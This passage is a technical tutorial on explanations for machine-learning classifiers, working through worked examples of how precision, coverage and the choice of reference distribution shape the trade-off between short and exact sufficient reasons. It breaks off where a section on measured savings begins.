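# Short explanations versus reliable ones: how to choose the trade-off in machine-learning explanations

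## What a short reason claims and how it can mislead

A classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a list of feature values, such as an applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, but the people affected by the labels, and those who have to audit or defend them, want to know why a given input got its label. Explainable AI is the field that tries to answer this question. Some of its methods give every feature an importance score. Others name a few features and their values as sufficient for the label, as in "refused because income is low".

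Anyone with access to the model can test a short reason such as "the loan was refused because the applicant's income is low", which is an advantage over a list of scores. They can check whether the model also refuses other applicants with low incomes. Often it refuses most of them but approves a few, perhaps those who own a house or want to borrow very little. Adding these circumstances to the reason removes the exceptions but makes the reason longer, and a reason with no exceptions may be too long to use. We therefore have to choose how much reliability to give up for brevity, and we need exact definitions of both to choose sensibly.

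### Definitions on a five-feature model

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The input has five features, each either 0 or 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and returns the label 1 if the sum reaches 5 and the label 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad 5x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3 + 2x_4 - x_5 \ge 5.$$

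The *instance*, the input whose output needs explaining, is x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Its sum is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the model returns 1.

A *reason* is a subset S of the features, together with their values in the instance. For example, the reason {1, 3} consists of feature 1 with value 1 and feature 3 with value 0. A *completion* of a reason is any input z that agrees with the instance on the features in S ($z_S = x_S$); it may differ elsewhere. Since {1, 3} leaves three features free, it has 2³ = 8 completions, including the instance itself.

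A reason is an *exact sufficient reason* if every completion gets the same label as the instance:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

The full list of five features passes this test trivially, because its only completion is the instance itself. Testing {1, 3} requires going through its eight completions.

| Completion | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 |
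| (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | **0** |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 7 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the instance | 6 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | 1 |

One completion breaks the reason. In (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) feature 5 takes 1 away from the sum, and neither feature 2 nor feature 4 is there to make up for it. So {1, 3} is not exact, though it comes close, and *precision* measures how close:

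$$\text{prec}(S) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\,[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S \,].$$

Precision is the probability that a random completion gets the same label as the instance, and the *error* of a reason is one minus its precision. Completions are drawn from a probability distribution D, called the *reference distribution*. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states the definition for any D. Subercaseaux and colleagues use the uniform distribution, under which all completions are equally likely, so precision is the fraction of completions that get the same label as the instance. For example, {1, 3} has precision 7/8 and error 1/8. A user who can tolerate some error sets a *precision threshold* δ and accepts any reason S with prec(S) ≥ δ. Setting δ = 1 requires an exact sufficient reason, provided D gives every completion a nonzero probability.

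The *size* of a reason, |S|, is the number of features in it. Its *coverage* is the share of all inputs to which it applies:

$$\text{cov}(S) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\,[\, z_S = x_S \,].$$

The reason {1, 3} has size 2 and applies to 8 of the 32 possible inputs, so its coverage is 1/4. When the features are binary and the distribution is uniform, each extra feature halves the coverage, so searching for the smallest reason is the same as searching for the one with the highest coverage. Under other distributions the two searches can give different results, since a reason that names one rare value may cover fewer inputs than one that names two common values.

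### The trade-off curve, and what each threshold selects

The best reason of each size is the one with the highest precision. Plotting that precision against size gives the *trade-off curve* of the instance. In the example, the curve reaches 1 at three features and stays there.

| Size | Best reason | Precision | Error | Coverage | Thresholds that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no features | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | δ ≤ 1/4 |
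| 1 | {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 < δ ≤ 1/2 |
| 2 | {1, 3} | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 < δ ≤ 7/8 |
| 3 | {1, 3, 4} | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 < δ ≤ 1 |

Someone who can tolerate one exception in eight can use a reason with one feature fewer than the exact reason. Dropping another feature, from {1, 3} to {1}, adds three eighths to the error and leaves a reason that holds for only half of its completions. The curve moves in steps, so many changes to δ have no effect. For example, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 give the same reason, while going from 0.87 to 0.88 adds a feature.

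The row for size 0 gives the baseline. A reason with no features has every input as a completion, so its precision is the share of all inputs that get the instance's label, here 8 out of 32. If a model refused 95 percent of all applicants, the empty reason would explain a refusal with precision 0.95, and a reader would learn almost nothing about what two features do from a reason that contains them and has precision 0.96.

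A longer reason is not always more reliable. Subercaseaux and colleagues list the precision of all ten two-feature reasons. {1, 3} ranks first with 7/8, {1, 4} is next with 5/8, and {2, 5} is last with 1/8, which is worse than naming no feature at all. The instance's values on features 2 and 5 count against its label, because feature 2 is 0 when a 1 would add a point, and feature 5 is 1, which subtracts a point. Adding feature 2 to {1, 3} therefore lowers the precision from 7/8 to 3/4, since it cuts the eight possible completions to four but keeps the one that gets a different label.

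A reason that meets the threshold is *minimum* if no smaller reason meets it, that is, if |S| ≤ |S′| for every S′ with prec(S′) ≥ δ. It is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets meets it, that is, if prec(S′) < δ for every S′ ⊊ S. For δ = 1/2, the minimum reason is {1}. But {3, 4} also has precision 1/2, and all its proper subsets fall below that, with 7/16 for {3}, 5/16 for {4} and 1/4 for the empty reason. So {3, 4} is minimal, although it is twice as long as the minimum reason. A procedure that starts from the whole instance and discards features one at a time will end with {3, 4} if it tries feature 1 first. Every minimum reason is minimal, but a tool that guarantees only a minimal reason gives a much weaker guarantee.

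### Where the definitions come from

Exact reasons came to machine learning from Boolean logic, where an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that makes the formula true, and a prime implicant is one with no unneeded condition. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied the idea to single outputs of a classifier and called the results prime implicant explanations. Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same concept through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it, so these reasons are also called abductive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, introduced the name sufficient reason to contrast it with necessary and complete reasons,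 and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) treats the three names as synonyms. These papers build minimality into the definition, whereas Subercaseaux and colleagues treat it as a separate property. The probabilistic version is older than the name sufficient reason. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, required only that a random completion keep the label with probability at least δ, and they compared the tension between δ and size to the "rate-distortion" trade-off in data compression. Their journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), which later work usually cites, presents this as an extension of prime implicants. The sampling method Anchors had put a probabilistic version into practice even earlier, and Shih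 and colleagues had already described it as a probabilistic relative of their own explanations.

### Why exactness makes reasons long

In the five-feature model, {1, 3} is not an exact reason because of a single input, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and excluding that input requires a third feature. This is true whether the input describes one applicant in eight or an applicant who has never existed. An exact reason has to exclude every combination of the remaining features that would change the label, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each binary feature left free. With twenty free features there are more than a million combinations, and the reason is inexact if even one of them changes the label.

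Wäldchen and colleagues therefore describe exact reasons as explanations under worst-case conditions, and they use images to show how demanding those conditions are. Researchers have built adversarial patches, which are small regions of an image designed to change a classifier's label. If such a patch could fit in the part of the image that the reason leaves free, the reason is not exact. So an exact reason for the label "dog" has to fix large parts of the picture, even if the dog is small.

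Ignatiev and colleagues measured the effect on twelve tabular datasets with between 9 and 32 features. They trained small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and computed a minimal exact reason for every sample. The average length per dataset ranged from 28.5 to 86.7 percent of the features, with a mean of 60.5 percent. In nine of the twelve datasets, there was at least one sample for which the procedure could not remove any feature. Only a small part of this length comes from the search, which can return minimal reasons that are longer than necessary. On the nine datasets where the solver also found minimum reasons for all samples, these still took up 52.6 percent of the features on average. On a nine-feature dataset about glass samples, the average length fell only from 7.82 features to 7.68.

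Ignatiev and colleagues computed minimal exact reasons for networks that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. On average, a reason contained 63.92 percent of the image's 784 pixels, or about 500. The pixels did not trace the shape of the digit. Many strokes of a 1 also occur in a 3, so the reason for "1" had to include pixels that have nothing to do with a 1 in order to rule out a 3. When the procedure tried to remove pixels from the top left corner onward, the bottom part of the image remained. Ignatiev and colleagues call the result perfectly correct from a logical perspective but concede that it may give a user no sensible hint of why the network chose that label.

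Exact reasons can be short, and their length depends on the model as well as the data. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Across all its possible outputs, it has 506 exact reasons, none shorter than nine votes and one as long as thirteen. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data. For one Republican whose shortest reason under the first classifier had nine votes, they found minimal exact reasons of three to five votes under the networks. Subercaseaux and colleagues, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing, consider explanations with more than nine features probably too large for people. They also construct a linear model with a thousand features in which the exact reason needs 251 of them, while a single feature has a precision above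 0.999999.

### Exceptions, and readers who infer too much

A short reason can mislead because it is false for some of the inputs it applies to. Anyone who sees {1, 3} without its precision may take it for exact, and will be wrong about (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which fits the reason but gets the opposite label. Such mistakes are always about other inputs, since the label of the instance itself is known. They matter to an auditor who uses the reason to predict what the model will do next, or to a refused applicant who learns that someone with an equally low income got the loan. "Refused because income is low" reads the same whether its precision is 0.999 or 0.5. The person who supplies the reason can fix this by stating its error next to it.

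No such number helps a reader who takes "enough" to mean "necessary", a mistake that is possible even when the reason has no exceptions. Shih and colleagues give another classifier, for university admissions, with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam, and good grades. It rejects an applicant with "no" on all four, and there are five different exact reasons for the rejection, each two features long. Suppose the university tells her only that she has no work experience and failed the exam. Both are true, and the classifier rejects every applicant with those two features. She finds a job, passes the exam and applies again, but the classifier rejects her again because it always rejects repeat applicants with poor grades, which was one of the four reasons the university didn't give her.

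What she needed was an answer to a different question, namely which features would have to change for the label to change. Bassan and colleagues call such a set a *contrastive reason*. Formally, S is a contrastive reason if some input that differs from the instance only on features in S gets another label:

$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \ne f(x) \quad\text{for some } z,$$

where the semicolon joins the values of z on S to the values of x on the remaining features. In Shih and colleagues' table of all sixteen possible applicants, the smallest such set for her is work experience and grades. It shares one feature with the reason she got.

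Darwiche and Hirth hold that one may say a classifier gave a label *because* of certain features only if those features are the only minimal exact reason for it. They describe an applicant, Greg, whom a different admissions classifier accepts. Passing the exam and having applied before is enough for acceptance, and so is passing the exam and having work experience, so neither pair may follow the word "because". Only the exam appears in both pairs, and only the exam is necessary, in the sense that changing it alone would change the label. The five-feature model meets the standard, since its only minimal exact reason is {1, 3, 4}, and changing any one of those features turns the label to 0. Even there, each feature is necessary only while all the others stay fixed. Changing feature 2 along with feature 4 gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which keeps the label 1. Few real outputs would pass the test; the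 Republican's classification, for example, had thirty minimal exact reasons. The rule seems too strict for ordinary speech, but it does show that an everyday "because" can leave out many other sufficient reasons.

There is some evidence that readers fill such gaps themselves. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of single outputs from a credit model, given as importance scores, as changes that would lead to another output, or as curves of the model's score against one feature. Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation stated. When asked for something it did not contain, they tended to make up plausible assumptions and answer anyway, often without noticing. Giving them further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In a follow-up online study with 316 participants,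 people got better at spotting unsupported conclusions when a chatbot told them what the explanation they had could not establish and then supplied one that could. Xuan, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had found in a user study that people were especially likely to over-read the formats they understood most easily, and were overconfident in their wrong readings. Neither study tested sufficient reasons, so applying these findings to them is a guess. But a condition of two or three features in plain words is about as easy to understand as an explanation gets, so if the 2023 finding carries over, readers may be especially likely to over-read it.

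Readers can also apply a reason where it does not hold. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two inputs which share an exact reason must get the same label, but the reason does not determine the label of inputs that do not match it. A reader told "refused because income is low" may conclude that high earners get approved, or that the model relies mainly on income, and neither follows. An inexact reason can fail even for inputs that match it, because its precision depends on the reference distribution. The figure of 7/8 for {1, 3} assumes that the three free features are as likely to be 0 as 1. If nearly all applicants have a 0 on features 2 and 4 and a 1 on feature 5, nearly everyone who fits the reason is an exception to it, and the precision of {1, 3} falls close to zero.

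## Choosing the cases a reason must hold for

Subercaseaux and colleagues draw completions uniformly, so a precision of 0.95 means that 95 percent of all possible profiles with the features named in the reason would get the same decision, including profiles that no applicant has ever had. Their example instead describes a share of applicants. A bank customer asks why her loan application was rejected, and the reason names a few features of her profile such that the bank would also reject 95 percent of the applicants who share them. The two shares are the same only if real applicants are spread evenly over the possible profiles, which is unlikely.

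The precision of 7/8 for {1, 3} in the five-feature model is likewise a share of equally likely completions. Suppose instead that features 2, 4 and 5 independently take the values 0, 0 and 1, which form the one exception, with probability 0.9 each. The exception then has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the precision drops to 0.271, although the model, instance and reason are unchanged.

The best pair also changes, to {1, 4} with precision 0.505, if features 1 and 3 are still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fixing feature 3 at 0 prevents a 3-point loss that would occur half the time, so it adds 1.5 points on average. Fixing feature 4 at 1 secures 2 points that would otherwise be missing 90% of the time, so it adds 1.8. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, ranking a linear model's features using only its weights and taking them in that order gives a minimum reason.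 They note that this argument fails when the features have different probabilities, and leave that case open. Only the exact reason {1, 3, 4} is unaffected, because it has no exceptions whose probabilities could change.

### Four kinds of reference distribution

The *uniform distribution* gives each of the $2^d$ possible inputs with d binary features the same probability.

An *independent-feature distribution* gives each feature its own probability $p_i$ of being 1, and the value of one feature carries no information about another:

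$$D(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i^{z_i}(1-p_i)^{1-z_i}.$$

The uniform distribution is the special case in which every $p_i$ is 1/2.

An *empirical distribution* consists of the rows of a dataset, all weighted equally. Among the rows that match the reason, precision is then the share that the model gives the same label as the instance.

A *local distribution* favours inputs that resemble the instance. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) define one with a locality parameter σ ≥ 0:

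$$D(z) \propto e^{-\sigma h(z,x)},$$

where h(z, x) is the number of features on which z differs from the instance x. Each difference multiplies the probability of an input by $e^{-\sigma}$, so the formula splits into one factor per feature. Each feature therefore flips independently, with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\sigma}}{1+e^{-\sigma}}.$$

At σ = 0 this is 1/2, which gives the uniform distribution again. Sampling is easy because it only requires keeping the features in the reason fixed and tossing a biased coin for each of the others.

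| σ | Chance that a feature flips | Average flips among 20 free features | Precision of {1, 3} | Precision of the empty reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0.856 | 0.47 |
| 1.75 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.893 | 0.65 |

Making the distribution more local can lower a reason's precision. The one exception to {1, 3} differs from the instance only on feature 4, so a moderate σ makes it more likely, and precision falls before it rises as σ increases. At very high σ, nearly every completion is the instance itself, so any reason, even one with no features, has a precision close to 1. Koriche and colleagues, who use σ to fit sparse linear explanations, found that error fell on three of four datasets as σ rose from 0 to 1.75. Some of that fall is expected because a higher σ makes the task easier.

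The same σ can also flip very different numbers of features in different datasets. The sixteen datasets in the study have between 12 and 1,652 binary features. At σ = 1, an input drawn without any fixed features differs from the instance on about 3 features in the smallest dataset and about 444 in the largest. Anyone who reports σ should therefore also report the average number of flips.

### What speaks for each

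An auditor who wants to know how often a reason will hold for real applicants would naturally test it on a dataset of real applicants. Bassan and colleagues note that the true distribution is often too hard to approximate accurately, and that a fixed dataset can be used instead. A dataset also preserves the dependencies between features, which independent sampling removes. In the five-feature model, suppose features 2, 4 and 5 are each 1 half the time, but features 4 and 5 always have the same value. The exception to {1, 3} occurs only when features 4 and 5 differ, so it never occurs and the precision is 1. If they always have opposite values, the precision is 3/4. An independent-feature distribution with the same probabilities gives 7/8 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

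The drawback of using a dataset is that long reasons match few rows. If each binary feature in a reason halves the number of matches, ten features reduce 48,842 rows to about 48. Even if a reason holds for all twenty rows it matches, its error rate in the population they came from could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A reason with precision 1 on a dataset also need not be exact, because that precision is measured only on inputs in the dataset.

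When there are too few rows, one can fit a statistical model to the features and draw completions from it. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) does this to reason about a classifier's behaviour on realistic inputs while still giving probabilistic guarantees. Those guarantees assume that the fitted model is accurate, so any error in the model carries over to the stated precision.

Realistic sampling also gives rare cases little weight, however much they matter. Suppose a reason for refusal applies to 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are self-employed, and the model approves those 50 and refuses the other 950. The reason's precision is 0.95, yet it is wrong for all 50 self-employed applicants. Uniform sampling may give such a group more weight, but only by accident. It is better to measure precision separately in each group that matters and require it to meet the threshold in all of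 them.

The uniform distribution needs no data, is easy to sample, and makes some hard calculations feasible. It also covers inputs that no dataset contains, which helps when testing a model on unusual or hostile inputs. But it may put most of its weight on combinations that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man or a five-year-old with a mortgage, and an exception to the reason among those doesn't matter to a loan applicant.

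A local distribution suits a different question, which is whether the output would stay the same if some details of this case changed. The answer is useful to an applicant whose circumstances may change slightly. However, independent flips can still produce impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical attribute with more than four values into four brackets, with one binary feature per bracket. At σ = 1, independent flips leave exactly one of the four features on in only about 40 percent of samples. In the rest, a person falls into several income brackets at once or into none. They propose future work on explanations in terms of whole attributes and on distributions that follow the dependencies in the data.

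### Making completions for tables, text and images

Once a distribution is chosen in principle, a program still needs a way to generate the completions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define precision relative to a "perturbation distribution" and build it differently for each kind of data.

For tabular data, one method fixes the features in the reason and samples the remaining, free features together from a row of a validation dataset. This preserves the correlations among the free features, but it preserves their correlations with the fixed features only if the sampled row matches the reason. If a program instead takes any row and overwrites the fixed features, the reason "retired" can produce a retired 19-year-old student. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that the Anchors software can generate samples outside the input distribution. That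 paper treats all inputs as equally possible, so for a fair comparison it tests Anchors twice, once with the training data and once with uniform samples.

For text, a reason is a set of words, and a completion keeps those words and changes others. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the reason is that "not" and "bad" are both present. They replace the other words with random words of the same part of speech, preferring similar meanings, so that the sentence stays coherent and keeps its length. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* implements the method with three replacement options: a marker for an unknown word (the default), similar words, or words proposed by a language model. The marker is simple, but it tests how the model reacts to gaps that real reviews do not have. By default, the module replaces each word outside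 the reason with probability 0.5, and changing this probability changes the distribution of completions.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, keep the patches that make up the reason, and cover the rest with another image. They call the resulting distribution "quite unrealistic". In their example, the network predicts "beagle" with more than 90 percent confidence even when parts of the dog appear underwater, in the sky or on a human body.

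Such completions can still reveal something about a model. Another system in the same paper answers questions about a photograph of a dog. Asked what animal the picture shows, it answers "dog", and the explanation gives the single word "What" as the reason. The system also answers "dog" to one of the completions, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask this, but a developer can see from the answer that the system can ignore nearly all of a question. However, precision computed from such questions doesn't estimate how often the reason will hold for questions people actually ask.

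### What counts as the same output

Precision also depends on when two outputs count as the same. For a classifier, the usual test is whether the labels agree. Models with richer outputs need a more specific test. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a translation system by checking whether a particular word appears in the translation. When "This", "is" and "question" appear in the English sentence, the Portuguese translation includes "Esta", but the rest of it can change. For numerical outputs, Koriche and colleagues use the squared difference between the two numbers, which measures how wrong a completion is.

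Even for a classifier, agreement on the label may be too weak. Many classifiers compute a score and derive the label from it, and a model that is 98 percent confident about the instance may be only 51 percent confident about a completion. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measure how far confidence can fall within an exact reason. They study gradient-boosted trees, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score s(z). The label is +1 if the score is at least 0 and −1 otherwise, and $1/(1+e^{-s(z)})$ is the model's confidence in +1. The *Minimum Confidence Threshold* (MCT) of a reason is the score closest to 0 among all its completions:

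$$\text{MCT}(S) = \begin{cases} \min_{z_S = x_S} s(z) & \text{if } f(x) = +1,\\ \max_{z_S = x_S} s(z) & \text{if } f(x) = -1. \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a model with two trees that labels iris flowers as *setosa* (−1) or other (+1). For one flower, petal width alone is an exact reason. Flowers that match this reason have scores of −5 or −3, depending on petal length, so the MCT is −3 and the model is at least 95.3 percent confident in *setosa* for all of them.

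A *confidence-aware abductive explanation* is an exact reason whose MCT also meets a user-set score limit c. When c = 0, it is an ordinary exact reason. The limit cannot be stricter than the instance's own score, because the instance is one of the completions.

To compute the MCT, Chagas and colleagues translate every path through every tree into a logical rule of the form "if these conditions hold, this tree outputs that value". A solver then searches for the completion with the least confident score. The procedure starts with all the instance's features and tries to remove them one at a time, recomputing the MCT at each step. It leaves a feature out if the remaining ones still meet the limit, and otherwise puts it back. One pass is enough because removing features only adds completions, which can never improve the worst score, so a feature that can't be removed now won't become removable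 later. The result is minimal, meaning that no remaining feature can be removed, but a different set with fewer features may exist.

The method was tested on four datasets with 10 to 57 features by explaining 100 random instances of each label. Each score limit was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the instance's own score. The averages for instances labelled +1 are shown below, with scores converted to confidence.

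| Dataset (features) | Confidence in the instance | Ordinary exact reason: guaranteed confidence, size | Limit at 50% of the score | Limit at 75% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.5 | 0.77, 4.4 | 0.81, 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.9 | 0.79, 5.6 | 0.84, 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.3 | 0.97, 6.0 | 0.99, 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.3 | 0.83, 17.5 | 0.89, 19.1 |

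Ordinary exact reasons guaranteed little more than the label, even where the model was nearly certain. Sometimes a stronger guarantee required few or no extra features. For one person in Adult, a census dataset, the model's confidence was 0.98, but a five-feature exact reason guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51. A six-feature reason guaranteed 0.89. The two reasons shared only three features, so adding a feature to the first would not have produced the second. The search found a reason of the same size with a better guarantee for between 1 and 34 percent of instances, depending on the dataset and label.

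Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest, but they measure it against the number of features in the dataset. On Spambase, the strictest limit adds about 10 percent of the available features to the reason, which makes the reason 44 percent longer. On Mushroom, the reason more than doubles in length. The increase relative to the reason's original length seems more relevant, because a reader has to take in every feature in the reason. The guarantee concerns the model's own confidence, which may not match how often the model is right.

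A user who accepts some exceptions can combine a confidence requirement with a precision threshold. In the five-feature model, suppose an output counts as the same only if the label is 1 and the sum is at least 6, which is the instance's sum. Only five of the eight completions of {1, 3} meet both conditions, so the uniform precision of {1, 3} falls from 7/8 to 5/8. The exact reason {1, 3, 4} still has precision 1 because none of its completions has a sum below 6.

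### Picking and recording the distribution

1. Write down who will use the reason and on which inputs. Predicting decisions about future applicants calls for recent data on applicants, asking what small changes would do calls for a local distribution, and looking for odd behaviour may call for unrealistic inputs.
2. Decide what counts as the same output, including any minimum confidence.
3. Choose the distribution before computing any reasons, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most flattering number.
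4. Generate about twenty completions and read them. If many could not occur, change the method or describe the result as a test on artificial inputs.
5. With a dataset, count the rows that match the reason. If there are only a few, collect more data or use a fitted model of the features.
6. Recompute the precision under a second plausible distribution and within each rare group that matters. Where the figures differ widely, report them all.
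7. Record the dataset and its date, or the feature probabilities, or σ with the average number of flips. Add how the program fills in the free features and what counts as the same output.

For {1, 3}, such a record could read: "The label stays the same in 87.5 percent of completions if all completions are equally likely, and in 27.1 percent if features 2, 4 and 5 independently take the values 0, 0 and 1, each with probability 0.9."

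## How much shorter a reason gets when exceptions are allowed

In the five-feature model, accepting one exception in eight made the reason one feature shorter. In some other models, accepting a far smaller share of exceptions shortens the reason by hundreds of features, while in others even a large share doesn't shorten it. The trade-off curve for an instance shows which case applies, so it is worth drawing before choosing a threshold.

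### Drawing and reading the curve

We write best(k) for the height of the trade-off curve at size k. The curve should start at k = 0, where its height is the precision of the empty reason. For a small model, a program can try every reason. With 20 features, for example, only 1,351 reasons have three features or fewer. An image of 784 pixels has about 80 million reasons with exactly three, so the program has to search selectively and may miss the best one. The curve it draws then lies on or below the true curve.

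A user who sets a precision threshold δ looks for the smallest size at which the curve reaches δ, while a user who sets a length limit looks for the highest precision at or below that length. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates the second case with an invented loan approval. The exact reason for the approval might need six conditions, while a limit of two could give a reason (income and debt ratio) with an error of 0.02.

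The words "at or below" matter because the curve can fall as features are added. Suppose there are three binary features, and the label is 0 when exactly one of them is 0 and 1 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 1) under the uniform distribution, the empty reason has precision 5/8, every reason with one or two features has precision 1/2, and the full list has precision 1. With a limit of two features, the most precise reason is therefore the empty one. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this drop cannot occur in a linear model under the uniform distribution.

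It also disappears when precision is averaged over all instances. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses this average to find one set of features for a whole model. Let q be the fraction of inputs with label 1 in a group that has the same values on the chosen features. Two random members of the group have the same label with probability q² + (1 − q)². This function is convex, so splitting the group by one more feature can never lower its average. In the three-feature example, naming feature 1 raises the average precision from 0.53 to 0.56 but lowers the precision for (1, 1, 1) from 0.625 to 0.5. An averaged curve is therefore a poor guide to a single output.

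### A saving of 250 features, and a saving of none

In the thousand-feature model of Subercaseaux and colleagues, feature 1 has weight 1000 and the other 999 features have weight 1 each. The model returns the label 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1250. In the instance being explained, every feature is 1. An exact reason must guarantee the label even when every feature left out of it is 0. It must therefore include feature 1, since the others add up to at most 999, and 250 of the other features, for a total of 251.

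If the reason names only feature 1, a completion keeps the label when at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. Under the uniform distribution this is like tossing 999 fair coins and needing 250 heads. The expected number of heads is 999/2 = 499.5, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{999 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} \approx 15.8.$$

The label changes only if the count falls almost 16 standard deviations below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, shows that the probability of this is below 10⁻⁵⁴, so the stated precision of "above 0.999999" is a very loose lower bound. The curve starts at about 1/2 for the empty reason and rises almost to 1 with the first feature. Adding the next 250 features removes only the remaining error, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁴.

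This saving depends on the reference distribution. If each of the 999 small features is 1 only a quarter of the time, the expected count is 249.75 and feature 1 alone has a precision of about one half. Raising the precision to 0.95 takes about 30 more features, though the resulting reason is still far shorter than the exact one.

Parity is the opposite case. Let a model return 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even, and take any reason that leaves at least one feature free. Pick one free feature and pair up the completions that differ only on it. Changing one feature changes the count by one, so the two members of each pair get different labels. Exactly half of the completions therefore keep the instance's label:

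$$\text{best}(k) = \tfrac12 \ \text{ for } k < d, \qquad \text{best}(d) = 1.$$

The reason must name all d features if the threshold is above 1/2, and the empty reason is enough otherwise. A local distribution helps only a little. If each free feature flips with probability 0.15, omitting one feature gives a precision of 0.85, and omitting five gives about 0.58.

Few real models compute the parity of all their features, but a larger model can contain a small parity. Suppose the label depends only on whether features 1 and 2 differ, and the other eighteen features do nothing. The curve is then 1/2, 1/2, 1 for zero, one and two features. A program that adds one feature at a time gains nothing from any first choice, and may pick several useless features before it reaches the right pair. Koriche and Bounia note that average precision is supermodular when the features are independent, meaning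 that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to any of its subsets. Stopping a search because the last feature added little is therefore risky. In their experiments on neural networks, a method that looks for combinations of features found the best set more often than one-at-a-time selection did, especially at larger sizes.

### How a small rise in δ can multiply the size

The thousand-feature model needs many more features only when δ is extremely close to 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a large jump in size can happen at any threshold. Let min(δ) be the size of the minimum reason. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, every increase ε > 0 with δ + ε ≤ 1, and every a > 0, there are linear models with d features, and instances of them, for which

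$$\frac{\min(\delta+\varepsilon)}{\min(\delta)} = \Omega\!\left(d^{\,1/2-a}\right).$$

The symbol Ω means the ratio grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Since *a* can be arbitrarily small, the ratio can grow almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

The proof uses a model with one feature of weight 1 and n features of weight 1/m. Every feature of the instance is 1, and the model assigns label 1 when the weighted sum is at least 2. A reason that names only the first feature holds for a completion when at least m of the other n features are 1. One can choose n and m so that the precision of this reason is slightly higher than δ, which makes one feature enough for δ.

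Suppose the precision threshold rises by ε. Naming a second feature guarantees one of the m required 1s, but that feature would have been 1 half the time anyway. The gain in precision is therefore half the probability of getting exactly m − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses. No particular number of heads is likely when n is large, so the gain is at most 1/√n. Nearly the same limit applies to each further feature, so a fixed increase in precision requires a number of features proportional to √n.

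The sizes below come from applying this construction to a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, using the largest m for which the first feature alone still reaches 0.90.

| Features in the model | m | Size at δ = 0.90 | Size at δ = 0.95 | Size at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 44 | 1 | 5 | 45 |
| 10,001 | 4,936 | 1 | 37 | 4,937 |
| 1,000,001 | 499,359 | 1 | 363 | 499,360 |

With a hundred times as many features in total, the same rise in δ adds roughly ten times as many features to the reason. The trade-off curve therefore has a long, gentle slope. In the middle row, each extra feature adds only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of precision.

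The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how common they are. It still matters to anyone who knows a precision only approximately, because an estimate within one percentage point of the truth can lead to a reason many times longer than necessary. As Subercaseaux and colleagues point out, approximating δ does not necessarily approximate the size of the reason.

### Measured savings

The measurements below date from 2021 and 2022 and cover small classifiers, so they are early evidence on how real curves look.

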